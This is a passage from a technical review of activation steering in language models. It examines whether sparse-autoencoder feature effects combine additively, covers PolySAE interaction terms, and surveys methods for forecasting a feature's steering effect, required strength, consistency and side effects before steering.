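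One experiment produced a single direction v and four coefficients. Adding v scaled by each coefficient steered the model towards a different task, and only that task. One task was to respond negatively to neutral requests, such as one for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. A language model judged the sentiment. This result contradicts Olah's claim that scaling represents intensity, because increasing the strength along v produces a different behaviour instead of more of the same one.

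In the other experiment, a vector v₁ steered towards one task and v₂ towards a second, but their sum steered towards an unrelated third task. This contradicts Olah's other claim, composition as addition. If neither vector alone raises the logits for the third task, their sum couldn't raise them through linear layers, so the third behaviour must come from a nonlinear interaction between the two vectors in the later layers.

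The sum v₁ + v₂ is the midpoint of a straight path from 2v₁ to 2v₂. That path would run from one behaviour to another through an unrelated third if the doubled vectors still steered towards their original tasks, but the four-task experiment shows that doubling a vector can change what it does. The midpoint of the path from v₁ to v₂ is only half the sum, which may be too weak to produce the third task. The experiments show that knowing what two vectors do separately may not be enough to predict what their mixture does, but they don't show how the output would change along a complete path.

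### Are trained vectors a fair test?

One objection is that Hewitt trained these vectors to behave strangely. Each vector has thousands of adjustable numbers, so gradient descent may find a direction that the network never uses. On this view, the linear representation hypothesis is about the directions a network uses to represent concepts, and vectors from SAEs or averaged activations are closer to those.

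Hewitt replies that there is no good reason to call those vectors more natural. An average of many activations is also odd in such a high-dimensional space, and trained vectors often steer better while preserving text quality. Hewitt asks anyone who relies on the distinction to define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples, but accepts that such a definition may exist.

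This reply is partly convincing, because dictionary features aren't the only vectors that can be used for steering. Shukla, in *Behavior Is Not Representation*, tested whether steering vectors for 950 concepts break down into the dictionary features for the same concepts in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. Across four steering methods and five layers, the matching feature was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. A vector can evidently steer towards a concept without being built from the feature with that label. But this doesn't show whether the vector or the feature is closer to the network's own representation, and inaccurate labels could explain some of the mismatches.

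However, a vector that steers well may still be unnatural, producing the right text through a computation that the model never performs on its own. The rotation test by Ma and colleagues suggests one way to measure this, because dictionary features added up better than other directions in the same space. An experimenter could similarly add each of Hewitt's trained vectors alongside features that are already active. If the trained vectors interacted far more than dictionary features do, that would support the objection.

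Hewitt's experiments establish that strongly non-additive directions exist in widely used language models, but finding them by search doesn't show how common they are. To estimate that, an experimenter would have to draw random pairs of features from a dictionary, add each pair together and count how often a third behaviour appears.

The evidence suggests that extreme cases are uncommon among features at natural strengths, since additive forecasts explained most of the variance at those strengths. There is less evidence at the higher strengths typical of steering. Qwen's disclaimer feature, which comes from a real dictionary, is a mild version of Hewitt's four-task result, and the search for more features like it was inconclusive.

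Hewitt agrees that some directions may be truly linear but objects to relying on linearity without checking. A forecast based on additivity is therefore a reasonable first guess for interpolation, but the experimenter still has to test it on the specific pair of features.

### Building interactions into the decoder

A standard SAE can't represent an interaction between two features, because its decoder only adds their directions. *PolySAE* illustrates this with the word "Starbucks". If features for "star" and "coffee" are both active, a standard SAE adds their directions in the same way whether the text is about the company or about someone drinking coffee under the stars. It needs a separate Starbucks feature to tell the two apart.

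PolySAE keeps the usual encoder but adds terms to the decoder for products of two and three activation values. If features A and B are active at strengths z_A and z_B, the reconstruction includes

z_A·d_A + z_B·d_B + z_A·z_B·d_AB

where d_AB is a learned direction for the pair. Storing a separate direction for every pair in a large dictionary would take far too many numbers, so PolySAE builds them all from a small shared set, often 64. For GPT-2 small this adds about 3% more parameters.

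If feature A's activation falls linearly from a to 0 while feature B's rises from 0 to b, then z_A = (1−t)a and z_B = t·b, and the new term equals ab·t(1−t)·d_AB, which is largest at the midpoint. Mixing sparse codes therefore gives a curved path through activation space in PolySAE, whereas a standard SAE gives a straight one. In principle, the curve could pass through the combined concept. Adding only d_A and d_B, as in the GPT-2 steering test with equal mixtures, leaves out d_AB and keeps the path straight.

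PolySAE features raised the F1 score of simple classifiers by about 8% on average across four language models, with similar reconstruction error. The learned strength of an interaction barely correlated with how often the two features occurred together (0.06), whereas the covariance of features in a standard SAE correlated strongly with it (0.82). This suggests the pair terms do more than record which concepts tend to appear in the same text. Adding the learned interaction directions also steered the output towards the combined concepts.

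These interactions differ slightly from those Ma and colleagues measured. PolySAE learns how a network stores combined concepts in the activation at one layer, but not what later layers do with that activation. Even with a perfect PolySAE, d_A and d_B could interact again in those layers. The pair terms could still help a forecaster by showing which pairs already have a combined meaning, such as "Starbucks", and what that meaning is.

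### Single features that beat the whole set

Even when every feature in a set helps, adding more of them does not always help more, which is another way an additive forecast can fail. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*, where they tried to steer models to answer from a passage that contradicted what the models had learned in training.

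Earlier methods choose the features whose activation best predicts whether the model will follow the passage, then steer with all of them, sometimes more than 50 in one layer. Zhang and colleagues tried the selected features one at a time on 200 questions. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, most features corrected fewer answers alone than the whole set did, but several corrected more.

If every feature had a positive effect and the effects added up, no single feature could outperform the set. Some of the features may have harmed performance, or they may have interfered with the useful ones, the explanation Zhang and colleagues prefer. Steering strength could also have contributed, because the best coefficient for one feature is usually larger than the best coefficient for each member of a large set, and a large combined push can break the output. Their result alone can't distinguish between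 these explanations.

They then chose features by their effects on one another. They strengthened each candidate in turn and recorded which other features became more active in the same layer and in later ones. Features that many others activated became the main candidates. For Gemma-2-9B, this gave eight features across several layers, and steering with all eight worked better than steering with any one of them. Across three models and two datasets, the method was on average 18% more accurate than the best method that steers with large sets of features.

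In the same model, a large set of features did worse than some of its members, while a small set outperformed every feature in it. An experimenter can't predict which will happen from the number of features and their individual labels. A pilot run might make that prediction possible, because Zhang and colleagues found much the same pattern of which features activate which others with 10 examples as with 200.

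### Features with unrelated meanings

Each set that Zhang and colleagues tested contained features for one behaviour, so the features could easily duplicate or interfere with one another. The same was true of the three Qwen features whose joint suppression damaged a soup recipe. Two features with unrelated meanings may interfere less, and most interpolation between distant concepts would use such pairs.

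The evidence that the effect of combined features follows from the parts is encouraging, though it comes mostly from demonstrations. The hair-colour exchanges by El Harzli and colleagues, the decoded sentence about shipwrecks and cake decorations, and the story about a homeless woman that Gemma generated when steered with averaged activations all contained what we would expect from the separate labels.

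Combining features was easier in these examples because the output had room for both concepts. A person can have any hair colour with any eye colour, and a sentence can mention several subjects. But a model that must choose one answer can't always express both features, even if their meanings are unrelated. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) reviewed whether steering methods can be combined without harmful interactions, and rated the evidence for averaged, trained and dictionary vectors as mixed or too limited.

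Features with unrelated meanings also don't always have perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in a two-dimensional space. If their directions are 120 degrees apart, adding one unit of the first lowers the reading of each of the other two by half a unit. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so the overlaps are usually much smaller.

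This overlap is a side effect but not an interaction. If A lowers the reading of C by 0.5 and B lowers it by 0.2, the two together lower it by 0.7. An additive forecast gets this right if each feature's effect on C has been measured, rather than assumed from the labels to be zero. A fair test of unrelated features would therefore compare them with closely related ones at the same strength and similar angles, and measure logits as well as text. No published experiment appears to have done this.

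### Between on and off

Even a perfect forecast for on-off combinations may fail along a path. If the strengths of A and B are the two sides of a square, the four runs in the numerical example measure its corners, where each feature is either absent or at full strength. A straight path from A to B follows the diagonal from "A only" to "B only". Its midpoint is the centre of the square, which none of the runs measured, and the path never reaches the corner where both features are at full strength.

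Suppose that each feature's effect is proportional to its strength and that the interaction is proportional to the product of the two strengths. In the example, the midpoint would then be

1 + 0.5·2 + 0.5·1 + 0.25·3 = 3.25

which is 0.75 above the straight blend of the ends. But if each feature has no effect below 60% of its full strength, the midpoint would be 1, as if the experimenter hadn't steered at all. Both possibilities are consistent with the same four results, so no amount of on-off testing can distinguish them.

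In nine of their settings, Ma and colleagues also tried subtracting half of each removed feature instead of all of it. The additive residual fell in eight of the nine, as we would expect if smaller changes cause proportionally smaller interactions. However, they halved every removed feature equally, so they didn't test increasing one feature while decreasing another. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim varied the proportions of two features and got a smooth curve, but they measured only how far the internal state moved.

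Adding half strength to the on-off test would cover this gap. Testing every combination of zero, half and full strength takes nine runs for each pair of features in one layer. The runs with only one feature active would show whether its effect curves or has a threshold as strength increases. The run with both at half strength would show how well these individual effects, together with the interaction measured in the on-off test, predict the combined effect at that point.

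## Forecasting the effect before steering

Steering with two features, each at half strength, shows how they combine, but a forecast has to come before that test. It has to rely on something that takes less work, such as examining the network's weights, recording its activations on ordinary text, or doing one short trial run. Researchers have tried to forecast which behaviour a feature will change, how strongly it must be steered to do so, how consistent the effect is across contexts, and what else will change. A method can forecast one of these well and another badly. Almost all the evidence concerns single features rather than mixtures.

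### Which behaviour changes

Arad and colleagues used the logit lens to forecast which words steering would produce. This technique takes the model's last step, which turns an activation into logits, and applies it directly to a feature's decoder direction, as if there were no layers in between. The 20 tokens with the highest logits form a list L. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear in L. For the output score, the experimenters ran the model once on the opening "In my experience," with the feature strongly amplified, and calculated

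P = (1 − r/V)·p

Here p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from L, r is that token's rank, and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is the increase in P over an unsteered run.

In two Gemma-2 models, features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores, and features in the last third tended to have high output scores. One early feature activated on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near zero. Strong steering with it made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A later feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

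Keeping only features with high output scores roughly doubled the number of words from L in the generated text. That test favours the output score, because both count the same words. The AxBench benchmark is more independent. At layer 20 of the larger model, selection raised the AxBench score from 0.293 to 0.546, but at layer 31 only from 0.387 to 0.470. The 0.293 comes from Arad and colleagues' own rerun of the benchmark without selection. AxBench had reported 0.191 for dictionary features, so using that figure as the baseline would overstate the effect of selection.

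A newer criterion ignores the words and measures how much steering changes the model's certainty. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, define token confidence as

C_k = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

where the sum covers the k most likely next tokens. ΔToken Confidence is C_k with the feature amplified minus C_k without it. The best results came from k = 1. If steering raises the top token's probability from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, the change is −0.69. The experimenters looked for features with large changes in either direction.

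Across three models, the average steering score was 0.15 without selection, 0.26 with output scores and 0.34 with ΔToken Confidence. Wang and colleagues report a 52.52% improvement over output scores, but that figure is the difference between two percentage gains over no selection. The average score with ΔToken Confidence is about 30% higher than with output scores. They grouped features by the size of the change in token confidence, steered with each group and kept the best one, so the result relied partly on steering tests and not only on forecasting. ΔToken Confidence can identify a feature that has an effect without showing what that effect is.

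The same study found that readable labels help little in predicting how well features steer. Wang and colleagues trained 90 dictionaries and compared how well a language model could describe each one's features with how well those features steered. For two dictionaries picked at random, the more interpretable one steered better about 65% of the time. After selection by ΔToken Confidence, this fell to about 54%, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance.

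### Activity against influence

Experimenters often find features for a behaviour by checking which ones are more active when the behaviour occurs. They may rank features by their correlation with the behaviour or by their coefficients in a linear probe. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that such scores generally can't determine what steering will do. Two networks could give the same output for every activation that ordinary prompts produce, yet respond differently when steering pushes the activations in a direction in which they never vary on those prompts.

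The network's gradient supplies the missing information, at least for small pushes. If F is the log-probability of a chosen answer and Δ is the change to the activation, the forecast is

average over prompts of Δ·∇F(h)

This is the same first-order approximation as the Jacobian forecast for a path, applied to one output. It takes one backward pass per prompt and no steering.

Guo and colleagues tested gradient forecasts on four models. When they removed single features, the gradient correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91% to 97% of cases where the removal had any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it used only the last token, so it often predicted no change for features active elsewhere, which counted as wrong. In one example, about the language spoken in Turkey, removing the feature that a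 discovery method had ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. The gradient forecasts were close to both results. The researchers chose this example after seeing the overall results.

The gradient's forecasts of steering effects became less accurate as the push grew. For very small pushes, they matched the actual effects almost exactly. When the push equalled the feature's highest observed activation, the forecast still had the correct sign for nearly all features. At five times that size, the actual effect usually differed from the forecast by more than half the forecast's magnitude.

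Discovery scores also work poorly for picking large sets of features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) took the 100 top-ranked features for a task and replaced the lower half with random features ranked between 50th and 150th. Some of the 32 random versions steered better than the original set. Adding features with similar decoder directions usually improved steering too, perhaps because a dictionary can split one concept among several features, only some of which score highly.

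### Fitting a map from vector to effect

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) had earlier tried to learn the effects of steering directly. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, they generated text from Gemma-2 2B with and without steering, then ran both sets of text back through the model and a sparse autoencoder. They defined a steering vector's effect as the average change in each dictionary feature. This measures what the model goes on to write about, while the gradient and the output score concern only the next token or a known answer.

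One feature activated on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January". From its label, one would expect steering with it to produce months, but the model wrote the digits of years. That makes sense in hindsight, because a year often follows a month in a date. Another feature activated on the word "say", and steering with it increased the activity of a feature for "hello".

The experimenters measured the effects of 50,000 decoder directions from a larger dictionary and fitted the linear map

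ŷ = xM + b

where x is a steering vector, ŷ is the forecast change in each feature, and M and b are the fitted numbers. To steer towards feature j, they started with column j of M, which is the direction with the largest forecast effect on j for its length. They then subtracted a direction associated with the changes that most steering vectors cause. They called the method SAE-Targeted Steering. On a combined score for topic and coherence, it beat both decoder directions and averaged-activation vectors on seven of nine topics. For London, it scored 0.58 and the decoder direction scored 0.01.

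The map evidently contains useful information, but Chalnev and colleagues report how well the resulting vectors steered, not how accurately the map forecast the effects of new vectors. They also tried using the map to solve for a vector that would change only the target feature. This did worse on all nine topics, scoring 0.05 for London. The map may therefore forecast a vector's main effect better than its side effects, although solving for a vector this way can also magnify small errors in the map.

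### How strong a push

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to forecast the steering coefficient a feature needs. They tested refusal-related features on 100 safety prompts and recorded the smallest coefficient that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

α* = min{α : B(α) − B(0) ≥ 0.10}

B(α) is the share of prompts the model refuses at coefficient α. The experimenters tried only eight positive coefficients, from 0.25 to 20.

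The main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. Calculating it requires only the dictionary's weights. Features in denser neighbourhoods tended to need a smaller push. The rank correlation between density and α* was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, at −0.546, and was −0.288 at the same layer of the 2-billion-parameter model. In Llama-3.1 8B, the best predictor was similarity to the single closest direction, with a correlation of −0.266.

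Khan and colleagues propose that steering along one feature's direction also strengthens neighbouring features, which helps if those features promote refusal too. In Gemma-2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as closely aligned with an average refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. If this explanation is right, having many close neighbours helps only when they promote the intended behaviour. The study tested only refusal, so it is unclear how well the result applies to other behaviours.

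Qwen3 8B was an exception. Its features in dense neighbourhoods were more likely to miss the threshold at every coefficient. Among the features that reached it, density was unrelated to the steering strength required.

Khan and colleagues counted refusals with a keyword search, which found only 46 of the 80 that an independent judge identified, a recall of 57.5%. They expect the missed refusals to have weakened their correlations. But the search agreed with the judge less often at high steering coefficients, and an error that varies with steering strength could distort a correlation in either direction.

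### Why ranking is easier than predicting amounts

The same geometry that ranked features moderately well barely predicted the value of α*. Khan and colleagues combined three predictors in a regression on the logarithm of α* and tested it on features left out of the fit. In the four Gemma settings where most features reached the threshold, R² was between −0.005 and 0.068, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

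A forecaster can rank features correctly and still predict their coefficients poorly. Suppose four features need coefficients of 2, 3, 5 and 10, and the forecaster predicts 6, 7, 8 and 9. The order is right, but the squared errors add up to 42, compared with 38 for guessing the average of 5 every time. Regression can correct a systematic error like this one, but only if the relation between density and α* has a stable shape that can be estimated from a small sample.

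A correlation of −0.29 explains only about 8% of the variance, so a low R² is unsurprising in the smaller Gemma model. The experimenters also tried so few coefficients that nearly all the features that reached the threshold at layer 20 of that model had an α* of 2, 3 or 5, and a feature that needed 3.1 would count as 5.

Sorting features into two groups is also easier than predicting the coefficient each one needs. A classifier using the same predictors separated features that needed a coefficient of 3 or less from the rest with an AUROC of 0.610 to 0.822, depending on the model and layer. That is enough to decide which features to try first, but not to choose a coefficient without a sweep.

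Forecasts of amounts may work better for vectors made from paired examples. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, averaged activations for wanted and unwanted answers, took the difference μ as the steering vector, and calculated

SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr Σ⁺ + Tr Σ⁻)

The denominator is the total variance within the two groups, so the ratio is high when the groups lie far apart relative to their spread. In six models, the ratio correlated at 0.69 to 0.82 with how steeply a logit difference rose as the steering coefficient increased.

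That result covers multiple-choice answers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relation between how well the two groups separated and how strongly the generated text showed the intended trait. The two studies measured separation and success differently, so they don't directly conflict. A decoder direction doesn't come with paired examples, so an experimenter would have to collect them before calculating this ratio.

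### How consistent the effect is

Forecasting a feature's effect without knowing the prompt is possible only if the feature has much the same effect in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed individual features, each in many contexts, and compared the resulting changes in Gemma-2 2B's logits. Few features changed the logits in a consistent direction.

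Value-like features carry fixed information, such as which country a city is in, while pointer-like features help with an operation, such as copying an earlier word. The effects of value-like features more often varied within a few directions. The effects of pointer-like features were mostly scattered, as expected when the word to copy changes from prompt to prompt. Even with an accurate label and a strong effect, a pointer-like feature could leave no single word or topic to forecast.

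Steering vectors built by averaging activation differences have a similar problem. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that these vectors worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples. Steering was more effective when the activation differences pointed in similar directions.

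Duan tried to forecast the consistency of dictionary features before steering with them. The study covered 300 features in each of four models and added one decoder direction at the last token of each context. If Δℓ_i is the change in all the logits on context i and Δℓ̄ is the average change, the stability of a feature is

S = average over i of cos(Δℓ_i, Δℓ̄)

Stability is 1 if the logits always change in the same direction. A second version ignores the sign of each cosine, so exactly opposite effects also count as consistent.

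The forecasts used four families of predictors, none of which requires steering:

- **Decoder geometry**, such as how similar the feature's direction is to its closest neighbours.
- **Activation statistics**, such as how often the feature is active.
- **Co-activation**, meaning which other features tend to be active at the same time.
- **Direct-logit footprint**, the overall size of the feature's effect on the logits if no layers came between.

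### What else changes

Duan measured side effects by counting how many features in a later layer changed by more than 0.05, from a fixed set of frequently active ones. Because a stronger feature naturally disturbs more of them, the main measure divides by the size of the intended change:

collateral per effect = (average number of later features disturbed) / (average length of Δℓ_i)

A regression on the predictors, excluding the typical strength of a feature's activation, gave these rank correlations on features left out of the fit:

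| Model | Forecast of stability | Forecast of number disturbed | Strongest single predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.55 | 0.56 | Crowded decoder directions (more features disturbed) |
| Pythia 70M | 0.59 | 0.61 | Direct-logit footprint (more features disturbed) |
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.40 | 0.38 | Length of the encoder weights (higher stability) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.63 | Direct-logit footprint (more features disturbed) |

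These correlations are well above those from activation frequency alone, so side effects are partly predictable. But the best predictor differed between models, and because each model had its own dictionary, the difference could come from either the model or the dictionary. Anyone moving to a new model would have to measure some features there and refit the regression.

Duan then ranked features left out of the fit and steered with the best and worst groups on new text. In GPT-2, the features forecast to be clean were more stable (0.61 against 0.54, ignoring sign) and had smaller side effects per unit of effect (3.5 against 4.0). In Pythia, they were clearly better only on stability. In Llama, they were better only on side effects (0.21 against 0.28), and the gain in Gemma was smaller still. Even the features forecast to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2 in Llama and Gemma, so their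 effects varied greatly between contexts.

In GPT-2, features with close neighbours disturbed more of the later features, and in Pythia they were less stable. Khan and colleagues found that features with close neighbours also needed a smaller push to cause refusals in Gemma and Llama. If both patterns hold within one model, the features that are easiest to steer will often have the most side effects. Khan and colleagues left this question for later work.

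The forecasts apply to very weak steering. Duan used a coefficient of 1 at a single position, whereas most steering experiments steer every token much more strongly. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured an average activation length of about 772 in a Gemma model of the same size. Adding a direction of length 1 would change an activation of that length by about 0.1%. In GPT-2, Duan also tried coefficients of 0.5 and 2. The advantage in stability held at both, but the advantage in side effects faded at 2.

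### Extending the forecasts to a path

No published study appears to have used these tools to forecast the effects of interpolating between two dictionary features. The extensions below are inferences from results on single features, and the numbers are made up to show how each would work.

Minimum coefficients could be used to predict where along the path each feature's effect will be visible. Suppose feature A needs a coefficient of at least a* to have a visible effect, and B needs b*. On a straight path from A to B with total strength s, A should remain visible until t = 1 − a*/s, and B should appear at t = b*/s. With a* = 3, b* = 5 and s = 10, both would be visible from t = 0.5 to 0.7. With s = 6, A would disappear at 0.5 and B wouldn't appear until 0.83, so neither would be visible in between. Forecasts that only rank features by how easy they are to steer can't distinguish these cases.

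An experimenter could guess what the model will write at the midpoint by applying the logit lens to (d_A + d_B)/2 and listing the top tokens. The top token could be a word that both features raise moderately, like the shared second choice that may explain the green mixture of apples and bananas. An experimenter could also look for dictionary features close to the mixture. If d_A and d_B are at right angles and a feature C has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with each, C's similarity to the midpoint is 0.85, compared with 0.71 for A and B. Both methods ignore what the later layers do, and Bhalla and colleagues found cosine similarity a poor guide to which features share a concept.

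Chalnev and colleagues' linear map can't forecast a jump or a new idea. For a mixture of two vectors, it gives

ŷ(t) = (1−t)·ŷ_A + t·ŷ_B

which is a straight blend of its two endpoint forecasts. Scaling each mixture back to length 1 would bend the curve slightly, but only because of the change in length. The map would still be useful as a baseline, because any consistent departure from it would have to come from non-linearity or from errors in the endpoint forecasts.

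Gradients offer more. Suppose the experimenter has run the model with each feature alone, so that an output m and its slope m′ along the path are known at both ends. The simplest smooth curve that fits all four numbers, a cubic, predicts

m(½) ≈ [m(0) + m(1)]/2 + [m′(0) − m′(1)]/8

This forecast can fail when the path has plateaus. If the output is flat at both ends, both slopes are zero and the formula puts the midpoint exactly halfway between the two endpoint values, even if the output switched completely at t = 0.3.

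Taking gradients at more points along the path would reveal the switch. Wurgaft and colleagues describe a geometry of this kind, in which the length of a step depends on how much it changes the output. But computing each gradient requires running the model at that point, which already gives the output. The extra gradients could help an experimenter choose a better path, but they wouldn't be a forecast.

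### Why two good endpoint forecasts may not be enough

An interaction between features A and B appears only when both are present. Even if an experimenter knew exactly what each feature does alone at every strength, a forecast for the middle of the interpolation could still be wrong by any amount.

Forecasting the effect of steering with two features together requires an estimate of their interaction, either from a run that steers with both or from the network's curvature. For a small push, the second-order term d_AᵀHd_B is enough. An experimenter can compute it at the unsteered activation from how the gradient along d_A changes in the direction of d_B, which takes about as much compute as a few ordinary gradients. First-order forecasts had mostly failed at five times the maximum activation, so this correction would probably also fail at such strengths.

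Steering halfway between two features can have inconsistent effects even if each feature's own effect is consistent and the two don't interact. Suppose A raises a logit by 10 on average and B lowers it by 10, and each effect varies between contexts by about 1. At the midpoint, the average effects cancel but a variation of about 0.7 remains, so steering raises the logit in some contexts and lowers it in others. High stability scores for A and B wouldn't reveal this, but a gradient calculated for each prompt could.

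To test these extensions, an experimenter could draw random pairs of features and record three forecasts for each pair before mixing the features: where the output will switch, which words will be most likely at the midpoint, and whether the text will stay coherent. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than linear interpolation between the logits measured at the two endpoints. The test would also need prompts and pairs that weren't used to develop the forecasts. Even then, a rule that works in one model may not work in another.
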